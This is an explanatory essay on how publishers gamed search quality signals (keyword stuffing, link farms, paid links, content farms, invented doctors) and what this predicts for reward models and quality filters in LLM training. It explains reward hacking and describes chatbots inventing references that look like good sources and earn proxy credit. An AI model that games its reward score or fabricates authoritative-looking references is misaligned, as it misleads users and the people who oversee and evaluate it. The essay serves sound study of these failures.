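# What two decades of gaming search quality signals predict about reward models that score expertise

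## How search engines, reward models and data filters score quality

Search engines rank web pages partly by their estimated quality. Developers of large language models make similar estimates at two points. First, a classifier called a quality filter selects which web documents enter a model's training data. Later, a reward model scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. None of these systems can observe expertise or honesty, so they score visible signs of them, such as a doctor's byline, links from well-known sites or a list of references. Web publishers have been learning since the 1990s to produce these signs without the expertise or honesty they are supposed to indicate, and their record may help predict what happens when a language model is trained against a learned score.

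An article on a website called Health Insider, bylined "Alexandra Pierce, MD", quoted an endocrinologist and a neurologist, and all three endorsed a diet app called Beyond Body. Silverman (2026) reported in *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* that the app was real but the doctors did not exist. Readers reached the article through advertisements on Meta's platforms, so it is not evidence about what Google ranks. Fake experts also appear in search marketing. A writer for Search Engine Land looked into a supposed general practitioner who had offered a comment on heat stress. Her profile led to the About Us page of a sex-toy shop, and the writer then found her name on half a dozen sites selling things like CBD oil and vapes.

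*Trust, truth and transparency* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy, 2026) reports how, in August 2025, nine chatbots answered six questions that a surgical patient might ask, such as the risks of gallbladder removal. Four of the nine invented references, and several of these resembled the best sources, with plausible article titles or made-up web addresses at the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American medical centre.

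The page and the answer both look supported to anyone who does not check. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) treats the two problems together because both the evidence for a health claim and the identity of the person making it can now be fabricated. Somebody decided to invent Dr Pierce, but a language model can invent a reference without anyone deciding that it should. The model produces likely sequences of words and, as Seifi and Seyfi (2026) point out in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, has no internal mechanism for checking that they are true. Whether reward training makes invented references more or less common is a separate, empirical question.

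Bylines and references are *quality signals*, features of a page, site or answer that a scoring system counts as evidence of quality. The score built from these signals is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Using a proxy is reasonable because doctors do sign medical articles and careful writers do cite their sources, so the signals carry real information, at least until somebody has a reason to fake them.

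### How a search engine combines relevance and quality

A search engine has to assess both the relevance and the quality of a page. According to *Automatically generating and ranking results*, Google's system first interprets the query, so that "change laptop brightness" also matches a manual containing "adjust". It then looks for relevant pages, most simply by finding the query's words in headings and text. Among these pages, it favours those with signals of expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, such as links from other prominent websites.

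The US Department of Justice's notes, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit in the antitrust litigation over Google's search business, give more detail. Kim calls the relevance part topicality. It combines at least the links pointing to the page, the words on the page, and clicks, which historically meant how long a user stayed before returning to the results. Quality is a separate score that depends mostly on the site and stays largely the same across queries, although a narrow technical query can shift it towards a more technical site. PageRank, Google's original link-based measure, feeds into this quality score as a distance from a known good source.

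Google does not publish the formula that combines relevance and quality, but a simplified example shows the incentive. Suppose page A scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.4 for quality, page B scores 0.8 and 0.7, and the engine adds the two scores. B ranks higher, with 1.5 to A's 1.3. A's publisher can gain much more by looking trustworthy than by making the text more relevant, since relevance is already near its maximum. Because quality is scored mainly for the whole site, raising it would also lift every other page there.

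Google's engineers build most of these signals by hand so that they know what to fix when something breaks. According to Kim, they collect data such as page content, clicks and labels from human raters, and usually fit a regression. They then pass the result through a curve such as a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends) and choose the threshold. Kim also said that a competitor with the right data could easily reverse engineer the quality score, because it changes so little between queries. He was concerned about rival search engines, but a stable score is also easier for publishers to target.

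Human raters affect search rankings indirectly. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes a typical task in which a rater compares two sets of results side by side, one from the current system and one from a proposed change. The ratings do not directly move any page up or down. But Kim listed rater labels among the data that engineers use to fit signals, so thousands of ratings together help to shape the function that scores all pages.

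### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In reward training the language model under training is the *policy*. The *reward model* is a second model, which learns from comparisons of answers to predict which answer people prefer. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A comparison is easier to give than a mark out of ten, but it leaves a gap, because training needs a number for each answer on its own. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and ties the difference between two scores to the chance that a person prefers the first answer:

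P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. From the difference of 1, the formula puts the chance that an annotator picks A at 0.73. If the annotator picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator picks B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the total penalty over many thousands of comparisons. The penalty depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change it.

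Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring score gaps from annotators' choices, and this is how a reward model learns to reward signals of quality. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers that are identical except that one answer in each pair has a list of references, and they pick the answer with the list 73 times. The best-fitting score gap is ln(73/27), or about 1, so the reward model will add about one point for a list of references. If no annotator looked the references up, nothing in the data separates real references from invented ones, and the model will add the point for either.

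Training then adjusts the policy to write answers with higher scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the standard objective as the average reward minus a penalty:

average r(answer) − β × KL(policy, reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of a reference model, commonly the policy before this stage of training. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes that drift, so a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference model to raise its score. Some developers replace the annotators with an AI judge, or the reward model with a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Wang and colleagues argue that these scores are still proxies, because an AI judge fails to notice some errors and a program that checks only the final answer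 doesn't assess how the model reached it.

### How a quality filter decides what a model reads

Before any of this, developers choose what text the model learns from. A raw crawl of the web contains far more text than they want, and much of it is junk. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method for filtering it. Developers pick a small set of documents they consider good, often Wikipedia, books, or collections of instructions and answers. They turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its content (384 numbers in the paper's set-up) and train a classifier to tell the good set from the ordinary crawl. The classifier then gives every crawled document a score between 0 and 1, and the developers keep the top fraction.

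With ten million documents and a fraction of 10 per cent, one million survive. If the last survivor has a score of 0.82, then 0.82 is the threshold: a document at 0.83 goes into the training data and one at 0.81 does not. For an ideal classifier the score has a simple meaning. Write p(good) for how likely a document is to occur in the good set and p(crawl) for how likely it is in the crawl. Then

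score = p(good) / (p(good) + p(crawl))

and a document three times as likely in the good set as in the crawl scores 0.75. No step in this involves checking whether the document is true. "Quality" here is whatever sets the chosen examples apart from the rest of the web, and a false article in the manner of an encyclopaedia may have plenty of it.

### Gaming, Goodhart's law and the difference from noise

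*Gaming* means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It is narrower than search engine optimisation (SEO), which means changing pages or links so that a search engine ranks the pages higher. An SEO consultant who persuades a hospital to write clearer headings helps its readers as well as its ranking, but inventing a doctor to raise a page's ranking is gaming. When a model in training games its score, researchers call it reward hacking.

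*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people or systems optimise for it. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and Keith Hoskin reformulated it in 1996. A year later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the popular, more absolute wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses school exams as an example. Marks normally track what students know, but students with a strong enough incentive may also cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge. In the paper's account, optimising for a proxy helps at first, but then the proxy stops tracking the goal and further optimisation does harm, a stage known as overoptimisation.

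Every proxy for quality has errors, and many are random, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button or a good page happens to have few links. If a scorer's errors average out to zero, its mean score over a thousand random answers will be about right. But choosing the answer with the highest score also selects for errors that raise scores. Suppose one answer is worth 6 and scores 6, while another is worth 3 but gains 4 points from an impressive invented reference. The second answer wins with 7, even though the scorer is as accurate as before. More annotators would reduce the random errors, but if they all find the invented reference impressive, that answer's average score will still be too high.

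The harm from optimising a proxy score depends on the score's errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the score as the sum of the goal and an error, and examines what happens to the goal as the score becomes very large. In the benign case, the goal keeps improving as the score rises, even though the score gets steadily worse at telling the top candidates apart. For example, if the goal and the error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal has three times the variance of the error, then about three quarters of each further point at very high scores is real improvement. In the strong case, extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. Raising the score then drives the goal towards its minimum. In the weak case, the goal stalls short of its best value.

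Reward training is more complicated because the policy's answers change as it trains. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is based on the fewest examples.

### Which parts of search correspond to which parts of training

| In search | In model training | Role in both |
|---|---|---|
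| Publisher | Policy | Produces text, and changes it in response to the score |
| Ranking system | Reward model | Turns visible features into a score |
| Search rater | Preference annotator | Supplies human judgements that train or test the score |
| Index | Training corpus | Holds the documents available for use |

The quality filter in the last row controls which documents enter the corpus. That row is the weakest comparison, because a page in the index must still compete for every query, while a document in the corpus becomes training text. The first row is also imperfect, because a policy has no motives or budget, as a publisher does, and has only the updates that training applies to it.

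### Why expertise is a hard case

The raters and annotators in the third row can easily judge some qualities, such as whether a page loads, whether a recipe search returned recipes, or whether an answer is in French. Judging whether a paragraph about heart failure is correct takes expertise. The people who most need an expert are usually the least able to recognise one, and many raters and annotators have the same difficulty as the readers they stand in for.

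Contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, rated answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, for truthfulness and other qualities. Until December 2024 they could skip a prompt far outside their knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question shown to someone with no scientific background. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, reports that Google then told them not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. The note is a sensible precaution, but the parts of a cardiology answer that a layperson understands are its order, its tone, its apparent confidence and the fact that it cites something, which are also the easiest parts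 to fake.

References look like an exception, because anybody can look one up. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, searched four bibliographic indexes for every title their models produced. One model, working without web search, gave the exact title of a real study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the number of an orthodontics paper in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Catching that mismatch takes patience but no medical training. The researchers did not assess whether a real paper supported the passage that cited it, leaving that to expert review.

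## Link-based ranking and fake links, 1998 to 2012

Search engines in the mid-1990s judged a page almost entirely by its own words, and publishers soon learned to repeat the words people searched for. In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show how repetition raises a page's score. Suppose "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, a frequency of 0.2, and appears in 4 of the 40 documents in a collection, which gives it a rarity of 40/4, or 10. The page then scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the query "apple". A publisher who adds another 30 copies of the word raises the frequency to 36/60 and the score to 6 without making the page more useful.

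A search engine can limit the benefit of repeating a word by ignoring repetitions past some point. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page describe a scoring method in which extra occurrences of a word raised a page's score at first but soon stopped counting. This doesn't stop a publisher from pasting in a whole dictionary so that the page matches thousands of queries once each, or from scattering advertising terms through a copied news article.

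The keywords tag was even easier to abuse. It was a line in a page's code where publishers listed the page's topics for search engines, and ordinary visitors never saw it. According to ClickZ's *Death of a Meta Tag*, Infoseek and AltaVista began reading the tag in early 1996, and by mid-1997 four of the seven major search engines used it. Lycos dropped it in 1998. AltaVista followed in July 2002, and its director of search blamed keyword repetition and spam. Google (2009) was still explaining to worried site owners in September of that year that a rival who put their company's name in his keywords tag would gain nothing in Google's web rankings.

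### Why a link looked harder to fake

Google's founders wanted evidence that a publisher couldn't simply type in, and they took the idea from academic citation. A link to a page is usually somebody else's decision, so it may show that somebody else found the page worth visiting. PageRank adds up these links, but a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself scores well, and for less if it shares that page with many other links:

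score of a page = c × (sum of score ÷ number of outgoing links, over all pages that link to it) + (1 − c)/N

N is the number of pages on the web, and c is the damping factor, usually 0.85. Brin and Page print the last term without dividing by N, which makes every score N times larger but leaves the order unchanged. The scores depend on one another, so a computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. In 1998 this took a few hours for 26 million pages.

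Brin and Page explain the formula with a "random surfer", who keeps clicking links but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page on the web. With c at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85 per cent of the time and jumps the other 15 per cent. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. If every page has at least one outgoing link, the average score is 1/N. A link from a page with ten times the average score and five outgoing links is worth 0.85 × 10/5, or 1.7 times the average score.

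In *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), Page, Brin and two colleagues warned that any method that counts "replicable features of web pages" is open to manipulation. But they thought commercial interests had almost no way to manipulate a personalised version of PageRank, in which the bored surfer always jumps to a chosen page or group of pages. At worst, they expected companies to buy links on important sites, and they considered this under control because links cost money. Standard PageRank lacks the protection of a chosen group, because its surfer is equally likely to jump to any page on the web, however worthless.

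### How a link farm works

A *link farm* is a set of pages linked together to raise the score of a target page. In *Link Spam Alliances* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked out the best arrangement for a spammer who owns k pages besides the target. Each of the k pages links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. The target's score is x, the score of each of the k pages is y, and L is the score that reaches the target through links from outside, after damping.

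An owned page gets one link, from the target, which splits its score k ways:

y = cx/k + (1 − c)/N

The target gets the whole damped score of all k owned pages, plus L and its own share of the random jumps:

x = L + cky + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second turns cky into c²x + ck(1 − c)/N. Collecting the terms in x gives

x = [L + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N] / (1 − c²)

With c = 0.85, a thousand owned pages and no outside links, the target page's score is 0.15 × 851 / 0.2775, or about 460 times the average page's score.

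None of this score reflects anyone's opinion of the target. The surfer lands on each of the farm's 1,001 pages by random jump as often as on any other page, and the links send most of those visits on to the target. The owned pages end up with about 0.54 of an average score each and the target with 460, so the farm's total is 1,001 average scores, exactly what 1,001 average pages would have. The spammer has concentrated on one page the score that PageRank gives every page for existing. Each further page adds another 0.46 of an average score to the target, with no diminishing returns.

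Links from outside are worth even more to a farm. The formula multiplies L by about 3.6 (1/0.2775) because score circulates between the target and the owned pages before it is lost. The link worth 1.7 average scores would add about 6.1 average scores to the target.

Two spammers can raise the scores of their target pages by cooperating. If each owns a thousand pages, and the two targets link to each other instead of back to the owned pages, each target's score rises from 460 to 851 times the average. Larger groups can also help, though not always every member. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated that if ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages linked their targets in a ring, the owner of the largest farm would do better alone.

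Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, by a search marketer who had read little more than the paper's introduction, objected that good link spammers no longer interconnected their pages and just took links from as many pages as possible. The paper's model partly matches that description, since the owned pages in its best farm don't link to one another either and its formula puts a high value on outside links. But the marketer was probably right about practice, because a neat farm is easy to spot. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also expected spammers to accept a lower score in exchange for a less regular farm.

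Link farms and similar schemes could beat plain PageRank. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011), a survey of the field, cites a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 had got there through link manipulation. Commercial search engines probably gave their users better results, since they combined PageRank with other signals and employed people to remove spam.

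### Links that nobody meant as a recommendation

Owning thousands of sites was too expensive for most spammers until the price of domain names and hosting fell. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina catalogued cheaper ways to get links. The simplest was to post a blog comment such as "Nice story" followed by a link to a casino. The blog's owner never chose to recommend the casino, but PageRank treated the link like any other on the page. Spammers also got their links into web directories whose editors weren't checking carefully.

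In a link exchange, site owners choose their links, but only to get links in return. Castillo and Davison point out that independent owners will take part only if each of them gains something, whereas a spammer who owns every page in a farm can sacrifice all of them for one target. A "honey pot" has no such limit. The spammer puts up something useful, such as a copy of Unix documentation, and hides links to the spam pages in it. People who link to the documentation in good faith unknowingly raise the ranking of the spam pages.

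Someone who buys an expired domain gets the links its previous owner earned without having to attract any, because links from other sites stay in place for some time after the domain lapses. Google had a specific policy against this by 2024. A buyer can also use an expired domain to place text in a language model's training data.

A different algorithm, HITS, gives a page a "hub" score for linking *to* good pages, and anyone can link to MIT. Spammers exploited this by copying large parts of the Open Directory, a list of websites compiled by human editors, which gave their pages thousands of links to respectable sites at once. Of the period's spam techniques, this is the closest match to a chatbot's list of impressive references, because both earn credit from the reputation of sources that contributed nothing to the text.

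Real, unpaid links could also mislead search engines. Search engines treat the words of a link as a description of the page it points to, which helps them find pages whose own text describes them poorly. During the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers used this to make George W. Bush's home page the first result for "miserable failure" in several search engines. The bloggers were independent and linked on purpose, but they weren't recommending the page.

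Spammers hid spam from visitors by writing white text on a white background, or by setting their servers to send one page to the search engine's crawler and another to everybody else. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina guessed that 10 to 15 per cent of the web was spam, based on three hand-checked samples from 2002 and 2003. Spam made up 6.9 per cent of pages in one sample, 8.1 per cent of pages in another and 18 per cent of sites in the third. The samples came from different crawls, and the judges may have defined spam differently.

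### TrustRank: starting from a few sites that a person has checked

Human experts could recognise most blatant spam, but checking the whole web by hand was far too slow. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed checking a small number of sites by hand and using links to assess the rest. They tested this on AltaVista's August 2003 index, which they grouped into 31 million sites.

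1. They ran PageRank with every link reversed, to find the sites from which a surfer could reach the most others.
2. They took the top 25,000 and threw out any that no major web directory listed, since many of the highest-ranked were copies of the Open Directory. About 7,900 remained.
3. Gyöngyi inspected the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178 as *seeds*. A seed had to be free of spam and under the control of an identifiable body, such as a government agency, a university or a company.
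4. They ran PageRank again with the links the right way round, but let the bored surfer jump only to the 178 seeds.

Trust then spreads from the seeds through their links. If a page has one link from a seed with two outgoing links and another from a seed with three, and each seed has a trust of 1, the page receives 0.85 × (1/2 + 1/3), or about 0.71. Pages further along get less, because each step divides the trust among a page's outgoing links and multiplies it by 0.85 again. This is the personalised PageRank of 1998, with the surfer starting from a vetted group of institutions.

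A link farm's pages no longer receive any random jumps, so the terms in (1 − c)/N disappear from the formula and leave x = L/(1 − c²). Without outside links, the farm's score is zero no matter how many pages it owns. But the formula still divides by 0.2775, so if one trusted site links to the farm, the farm multiplies the score from that link by 3.6, as before.

TrustRank depends on the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones, since they usually have no reason to. But comment spam, honey pots and expired domains all produce such links, and Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledged the first two as exceptions.

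To test the method, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and split the list into 20 buckets, each with 5 per cent of the total score. The first bucket held 86 sites and the second 665. They sampled 50 sites from each bucket, and 748 of the 1,000 were usable. Almost 20 per cent of the second bucket's sample, which had at most 50 sites, was spam. When they ranked by TrustRank instead, the top five buckets had virtually no spam. Spam sites from PageRank's second bucket fell by seven buckets on average, while reputable sites mostly stayed in place.

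Further down the list, the gain was small. Of the sampled sites in TrustRank's top ten buckets, 86 per cent were good, compared with 82 per cent of the whole sample. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so honest new sites among them got the same score of zero as spam sites. Gyöngyi judged both the seeds and the test sites himself because the team couldn't find an expert with the time. He had first watched professional spam-hunters at work.

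The results are still a good reason to have humans check the top of a ranking, where most users look. In the antitrust notes of 2025, a Google engineer described PageRank as a distance from a known good source, which suggests that Google came to use some version of the same idea. However, the judgement that spreads along the links is about whether a site is reputable. Nobody in the procedure checks whether a page about heart failure is correct, and a reputable site, such as a university's, can be wrong.

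Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a related method for detecting link farms directly. It compares a site's ordinary PageRank with the score the site keeps when only known good pages receive random jumps. A farm with no links from outside loses its whole score. The method flagged roughly 25,000 sites in AltaVista's index, and about 95 per cent of them were targets of very large farms. That accuracy applies to the biggest farms, however, and a spammer with a few well-placed links would keep much of the score and escape detection.

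### Paid links

A bought link can escape detection in this way. The owner of a respected site adds it for money, so it comes from a good page and doesn't need a link farm around it. The 1998 argument that cost would keep the practice under control holds only when a link costs more than it would earn the buyer. Castillo and Davison cite a 2005 estimate that a typical spammer expected around $6 per sale of Viagra and $20 to $40 per new member of a pornographic site. At $6 a sale, a $100 link would pay for itself after 17 sales. A policy in training doesn't have this constraint, because inventing a reference takes no money.

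Evidence about the size of the trade in links is poor. Comments under SEO Book's *Killing Google PageRank* (2006), an article on a site for search marketers, do show that the trade existed by then and that sellers used PageRank, Google's own measure, to describe their links. One reader worried about losing a lot of money if demand for links fell. Another remarked that people would sell links by PageRank for as long as somebody would buy them.

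### From ignoring bad links to punishing them

Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced the company's first public remedy, a "nofollow" label that blogging software could attach to links in comments. Google would give labelled links no credit in its rankings. eWeek's *Search engines bloggers team to fight spam* reported that Yahoo and MSN would also support the label, and quoted the hope that this would remove the main incentive for spammers.

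Willison (2005), in *rel=“nofollow”*, was also optimistic, but repeated the writer Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would keep posting everywhere in case they hit a site without the label. Automated posting takes so little effort that checking each blog first may not be worth the trouble. Pilgrim seems to have been right about the comments. *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2019) noted that Google had turned off comments on its own blog, where the label had failed to make them useful. This is only one blog, and the label may still have protected search rankings even if it didn't spare readers the spam.

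Ignoring a bad link is a weak deterrent, because the spammer loses only the price of the link. Suppose a link costs $50 and brings in $200 if Google misses it, and Google catches half of all such links. The spammer expects a profit of $50 per link (0.5 × 200 − 50) and keeps buying. If Google also demotes the spammer's site when it catches the link, and the demotion costs $300 in lost business, the spammer expects a loss of $100 per link (0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 300 − 50).

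Google had long removed or demoted some spam sites. On 24 April 2012 it announced an update, now known as Penguin, that would do this on a large scale. According to Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), the update would lower the rankings of sites that broke its existing guidelines by stuffing pages with keywords or using link schemes. An ordinary user might notice the change in about 3.1 per cent of English queries and, because Polish results had more spam, 5 per cent of Polish ones. The first version of Panda, an earlier update aimed at low-quality content, had affected about 12 per cent of queries. Google kept Penguin's signals secret so that publishers couldn't work around them.

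Penalties are also a problem because site owners don't control who links to them. If bad incoming links were enough to ruin a site's ranking, a company could buy some for its competitor. The example of link spam in Google's announcement avoids this problem because it was a page of garbled text with unrelated outgoing links, and whoever runs a page is responsible for its outgoing links.

It is hard to tell from Google's figures whether Penguin stopped the trade in links or moved it. The 3.1 per cent is the share of queries with visibly different results, not a measure of links bought or sold, and Google published it just before the update started, when buyers had not yet had a chance to respond. Links were also losing some of their importance by then. Weintraub (2011), in *What ever happened to PageRank?*, wrote that Google's original algorithm no longer worked as it once had, and Castillo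 and Davison reported a general belief that PageRank contributed little to the final ranking compared with other factors.

Their account of the preceding years suggests that Penguin probably pushed spammers toward other methods. Spammers had always targeted whatever they believed search engines were counting. They began with words, moved to links when the engines did, added comments and wikis when those appeared, and then faked the clicks and other usage data that engines had begun to use. Penguin made crude links risky to buy, but a high position in the results was as valuable as ever. A buyer who feared a penalty had reason to pay more for a link inside a real article on a respected site, where Google would find it hardest to distinguish from a genuine recommendation.

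## Human raters, written standards and invented experts, 2011 to 2025

A publisher could also fill Google's results without fake links, by producing ordinary articles cheaply enough. By 2010 several companies, which critics called *content farms*, were doing this on a huge scale. They picked subjects from data on what people searched for, paid freelancers a few dollars an article and earned money from advertisements. The best known was Demand Media, which owned the advice sites eHow and Livestrong.

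Daniel Roth, who had written about Demand for Wired, used the words "cake" and "butterfly" to explain the company's method in WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*. Demand's software found that people were searching for both words, that advertisers would pay well to appear next to them, and that few existing pages contained both. A second program gathered longer searches that included them. Proofreaders, paid eight cents a headline, turned these into "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelancer wrote the article for $15 and a copy editor corrected it for $2.50, for a total of a little under $18.

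Poynter (2009) reported that Demand estimated what an article would earn before commissioning it. The estimate depended on search rankings. Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* quotes the Wired feature's remark that an article on the fifth page of Google's results wasn't worth commissioning. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010), the company expected each dollar it had spent on articles in the third quarter of 2008 to bring in $1.58. At that rate, an $18 article would earn about $28, a small profit of about $10, but Demand was adding more than 5,000 pieces a day.

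Nicholas Spangler, the laid-off newspaper reporter who wrote the Columbia Journalism Review article, worked for Demand for about forty hours and earned $360. His first piece, on the medicinal uses of the conifer *Thuja occidentalis*, took three hours and paid $15. He spoke to no doctors, relied largely on a study sponsored by a drug company, and thought the article might be wrong. After that he looked for easy subjects and did less research. At a flat $15 an article, cutting the time from three hours to twenty minutes raises the hourly rate from $5 to $45.

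Demand had some checks. Software flagged several of his articles for plagiarism (wrongly, he says), and an editor rejected his piece on running a pony ride without ponies, partly because the International Yak website didn't list riding as an activity for yaks. But an editor could approve an article on medicinal plants without knowing anything about the subject.

It would be harsh to call all of this gaming. Roth thought some of Demand's output was worthless and some pretty good, and a person with wasps in the pool may only want seven adequate steps for getting rid of them. But because Demand started from the query, its articles were almost guaranteed to be relevant, and Google could push them down only with a decent measure of quality.

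### Panda, a quality score fitted to raters' answers

On 24 February 2011 Google announced a ranking change, later known as Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8 per cent of its US queries. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), the change would lower the rankings of sites that copied their content or added little of value, and raise those of sites with original research and analysis.

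Two senior search engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, described the method in an interview with Wired the following month. Google had sent pages to outside raters and asked, for example, whether they would give the site their credit card details or give their children medicine it prescribed. The engineers then built a classifier that put sites like Wikipedia and the New York Times on one side and low-quality sites on the other. Singhal compared it to plotting every site as a point in space and finding a plane that separated most of the good points from most of the bad ones.

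This makes Panda an early relative of the reward model. People judge a sample, engineers fit a function to their judgements, and the function scores everything else. Google has never published Panda's features, but an invented example shows the weakness of any such score. Suppose raters trust 90 of 100 sites with few advertisements and 30 of 100 sites with many. A classifier that uses only the amount of advertising will score every site in the first group at 0.9 and every site in the second at 0.3. A content farm could then raise its score from 0.3 to 0.9 by removing advertisements, without changing its articles. Using hundreds of features makes this harder, because a publisher has to guess and change more of them, but the score still doesn't measure trust itself.

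Google's main public evidence that Panda worked came from a browser extension, launched a week before Panda, that let people block sites they disliked. Panda did not use data from these blocks, but it demoted 84 per cent of the several dozen most-blocked domains. Google called this "strong independent confirmation". It is fairly good evidence that Panda caught sites people disliked, at least among people who install such extensions. But the test could not show whether Panda also demoted good sites, since an update that demoted every site on the web would have scored 100 per cent. Google gave no figure for good sites demoted by mistake.

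In April, Google extended Panda to English-language users worldwide and, in some cases where it had high confidence, began using data on the sites users had blocked (Google, 2011). The new signals affected about 2 per cent of US queries. In those cases, agreement with users' blocks was no longer an independent check on the score, because the blocks were now part of it. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reports that by August Panda was also running in other languages, where it typically had a noticeable effect on 6 to 9 per cent of queries.

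Panda scored whole sites, so a good article could lose its ranking because of weak ones elsewhere on the same site. It was still in use around January 2016, when a Google spokesperson quoted in Search Engine Land's *This day in search marketing history* described it as one of the core ranking signals. The same source says Panda later evolved into an algorithm called Coati.

### Twenty-three questions for publishers

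For ten weeks after the launch, Google gave publishers little advice beyond removing or improving "shallow" pages. Search Engine Watch's *Google* (2011) describes site owners who relied on Google's traffic to pay their mortgages, and reports that many sites had laid off staff. On 6 May, Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) gave publishers 23 questions to ask about their own sites. Besides the one about credit cards, they included whether an expert or enthusiast had written the article and whether it would look at home in a printed magazine.

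Google kept the ranking signals secret, saying that it didn't want people to game the results. The questions described what it hoped the signals would capture. Publishers could act on some of them mechanically, by correcting spelling, cutting the number of advertisements or lengthening articles that looked short. Other questions concerned things that a page doesn't show. Readers can't see how much quality control an article received, or whether the publisher hired an expert or just typed "MD" after a name.

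Google also advised publishers to remove weak pages, merge them into better ones or move them to another domain. Moving weak pages lifts the original site's score without improving any article, but it would be gaming only if those pages kept their old rankings. On a separate domain, they would have to rank without a boost from the good pages.

### How Google tests a change with raters

Google's instructions to raters are much longer than the list for publishers. They had reached 181 pages by January 2025 and have been public since 2015, according to *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a post on TheGuideX, a search marketer's blog. About 16,000 people were using them in late 2023. Google's short overview, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), explains that outside companies employ the raters, who must pass a test on the instructions before they start.

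To test a proposed ranking change, Google draws a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches. For each one, raters may see the results with and without the change, side by side, and explain which set they prefer. They also rate individual pages on two scales. "Needs Met" is how useful the result is for that search, and "Page Quality", which runs from Lowest to Highest, is how well the page achieves its purpose. Google also tries the change on a small share of real users, usually starting at 0.1 per cent or less, and compares their clicks and abandoned searches with those of a control group. Analysts and engineers look at all of this before deciding whether to launch the change.

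Google says in the overview that it needs people because its systems "often can't tell from the words or images alone" whether something is exaggerated or incorrect, so they rely on clues such as links from good pages. Raters can at least read the page and look up who wrote it.

### E-A-T, risky topics and first-hand experience

Raters judged a page's credibility by its E-A-T, which stands for expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Google has given the example of a health site that has content from doctors and is backed by a medical institution. How much E-A-T a page needs depends on its topic. Google calls a topic "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL, if poor information about it could seriously harm someone's health, finances or safety, or society at large. When to go to the emergency room is clearly such a topic, how often to replace a toothbrush might be, and how often to wash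 jeans is not. As a rough test, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) suggests asking whether a careful person would consult an expert to prevent harm, or whether most people would be happy to ask a friend.

In December 2022 Google added a second E, for experience, to its E-A-T standard. Google explained that someone filing a tax return needs an expert, but someone choosing tax software may learn more from a person who has used it. Its instructions for raters say that liver cancer patients can describe how they are coping with treatment, but that comparisons of treatments and life expectancies should come from experts.

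Trust is the central quality in the revised standard, and the other three qualities are evidence for it. Google points out that a highly experienced and expert scammer is still untrustworthy. It tells raters to start with a site's description of itself, then check independent sources, and to prefer the independent sources if the two conflict. To check IBM's site, for example, a rater could search for "ibm -site:ibm.com", which leaves out IBM's own pages.

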